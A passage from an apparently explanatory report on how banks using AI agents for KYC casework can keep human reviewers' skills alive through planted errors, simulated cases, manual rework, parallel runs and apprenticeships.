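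Not everyone in the AI group learned less. Those who asked the assistant for explanations or asked conceptual questions did much better in the quiz than those who let it write the code. The experiment covered a single short session, so it can't show what happens over a year. Anthropic, which published it, sells AI, but that commercial interest would more likely favour a finding that AI helps people learn. A bank trainee who asks an agent why a tenancy agreement is invalid would probably learn more than one who just clicks "next".

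Neither occupation is in banking. The closest banking evidence comes from the Chinese lender, where loan officers who had approved fewer loans than their colleagues added less to the AI's recommendations. This supports the idea that reviewers need experience handling cases, but it doesn't show that experienced officers lose the ability once they stop handling them.

Skill loss also weakens a bank's plan for working without the agents. The hypothetical KYC team used to complete 80 files a day with 24 people, and it now has 12 to 14. If the bank switched off the agents and everyone did casework at the old rate of four files a day each, the team would complete 48 to 56. It would complete fewer if some members had never assembled a file or had not done so for three years.

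### Keeping the skill alive

Banks can use planted errors to measure reviewers. The errors also give reviewers practice if the software immediately tells them what they missed. But each person gets little practice this way. If 1% of cases contain a planted error, someone who reviews 60 cases a day sees about three a week. Planted errors do more to keep reviewers alert to wrong answers than to teach them how to reach the right ones.

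Simulated cases can fill that gap, because a trainer can include situations that rarely arise. A reviewer may wait a year for a real customer with a registered power of attorney, but can handle five in an afternoon of exercises. But trainees know they are in an exercise and check more carefully than they would in normal work. Good exercise results therefore show that reviewers are able to find errors, and a bank still needs to plant errors in the live queue to learn whether reviewers catch them during normal work.

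Regular manual work is the closest substitute for the practice staff lost when agents took over their tasks. Airline pilots are a useful comparison, because autopilots took over most of their routine flying decades ago. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots' hand control had held up fairly well despite little practice, but they had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without the map display. The results suggested that keeping those mental skills depends on how actively pilots follow the flight while the automation is on. Nearly all the skill in banking is mental, which is a reason to expect it to fade in reviewers who only approve agents' work.

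Reviewers can stay in practice by doing manual work the bank already needs, which weakens the usual objection that such work adds cost. In the staffing example, 25 reviewers spend six hours each on cases, or 150 hours a day. If they spent a tenth of that time, 15 hours, working without the agents, the bank would need 28 reviewers. However, the bank already needs people to rework a random sample of unescalated cases from the original documents to estimate the agents' error rate. At about 15 minutes per case, reviewers could rework 60 cases a day in those 15 hours and finish a sample of 300 in five working days.

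This combination has a gap. A reviewer who reworks a finished file never has to decide which documents to ask the customer for, because the file already contains them. A few cases should therefore start with a customer and no file.

In a parallel run before launch, agents and staff decide the same cases separately and the bank compares the results. In the KYC team, four weeks of this would cover 1,600 files. If the agents got 2% wrong, staff would see 32 real errors of the kind they will later have to catch. That is only one or two for each of the 20 analysts, so the team should go through all 32 together. The comparison will also expose mistakes by staff, which gives the bank a fairer standard for judging the agents.

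Parallel running is expensive, because the bank pays for the same work twice, and its lessons go out of date when the model changes. But it lets the bank learn the agents' typical errors while it still employs analysts who know the whole job. If the bank cuts those analysts first, fewer people will be able to recognise the errors.

### Where the next reviewers come from

Practice can only maintain skills that staff already have. New analysts used to learn on the easy files, which agents now handle.

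An apprenticeship keeps some of those easy files for people. Suppose the KYC team of about 13 loses two people a year, and a newcomer needs two years of casework before reviewing agents. The team would then need four trainees at any time. The bank saved 10 to 12 posts when it introduced the agents, so the trainees would take up a third to two-fifths of that saving. If each trainee completed two simple files a day by hand while the agents processed the same files, the bank would also get eight comparisons a day between human and agent work, and a senior analyst could use each disagreement as a lesson.

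Two years of casework may be more than a reviewer needs, and experience of the old process can hinder reviewers, as it did at BNY. Well-designed simulated cases might teach the same judgement in six months. Nobody has published a comparison of reviewers trained in these two ways, so a bank that abolishes its junior jobs is relying on simulation without evidence that it works as well. The decision is hard to reverse, because the senior analysts who would teach the trainees eventually retire.

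Banks also have a reason to leave training to others, since a competitor that trained nobody can offer higher pay and may hire away the staff they train. Only 54% of financial services chief executives are concerned about whether their workforce is ready for AI, according to Oliver Wyman.

Trainees don't all have to be graduates. Oliver Wyman reports that more than 40% of Standard Chartered's employees use its "skills passports" to find courses and projects inside the bank. A retail bank could use a similar scheme to find future reviewers among call handlers whose routine calls now go to AI agents. The call handlers would need to learn the casework, but they already know the bank's products and how customers describe their problems.
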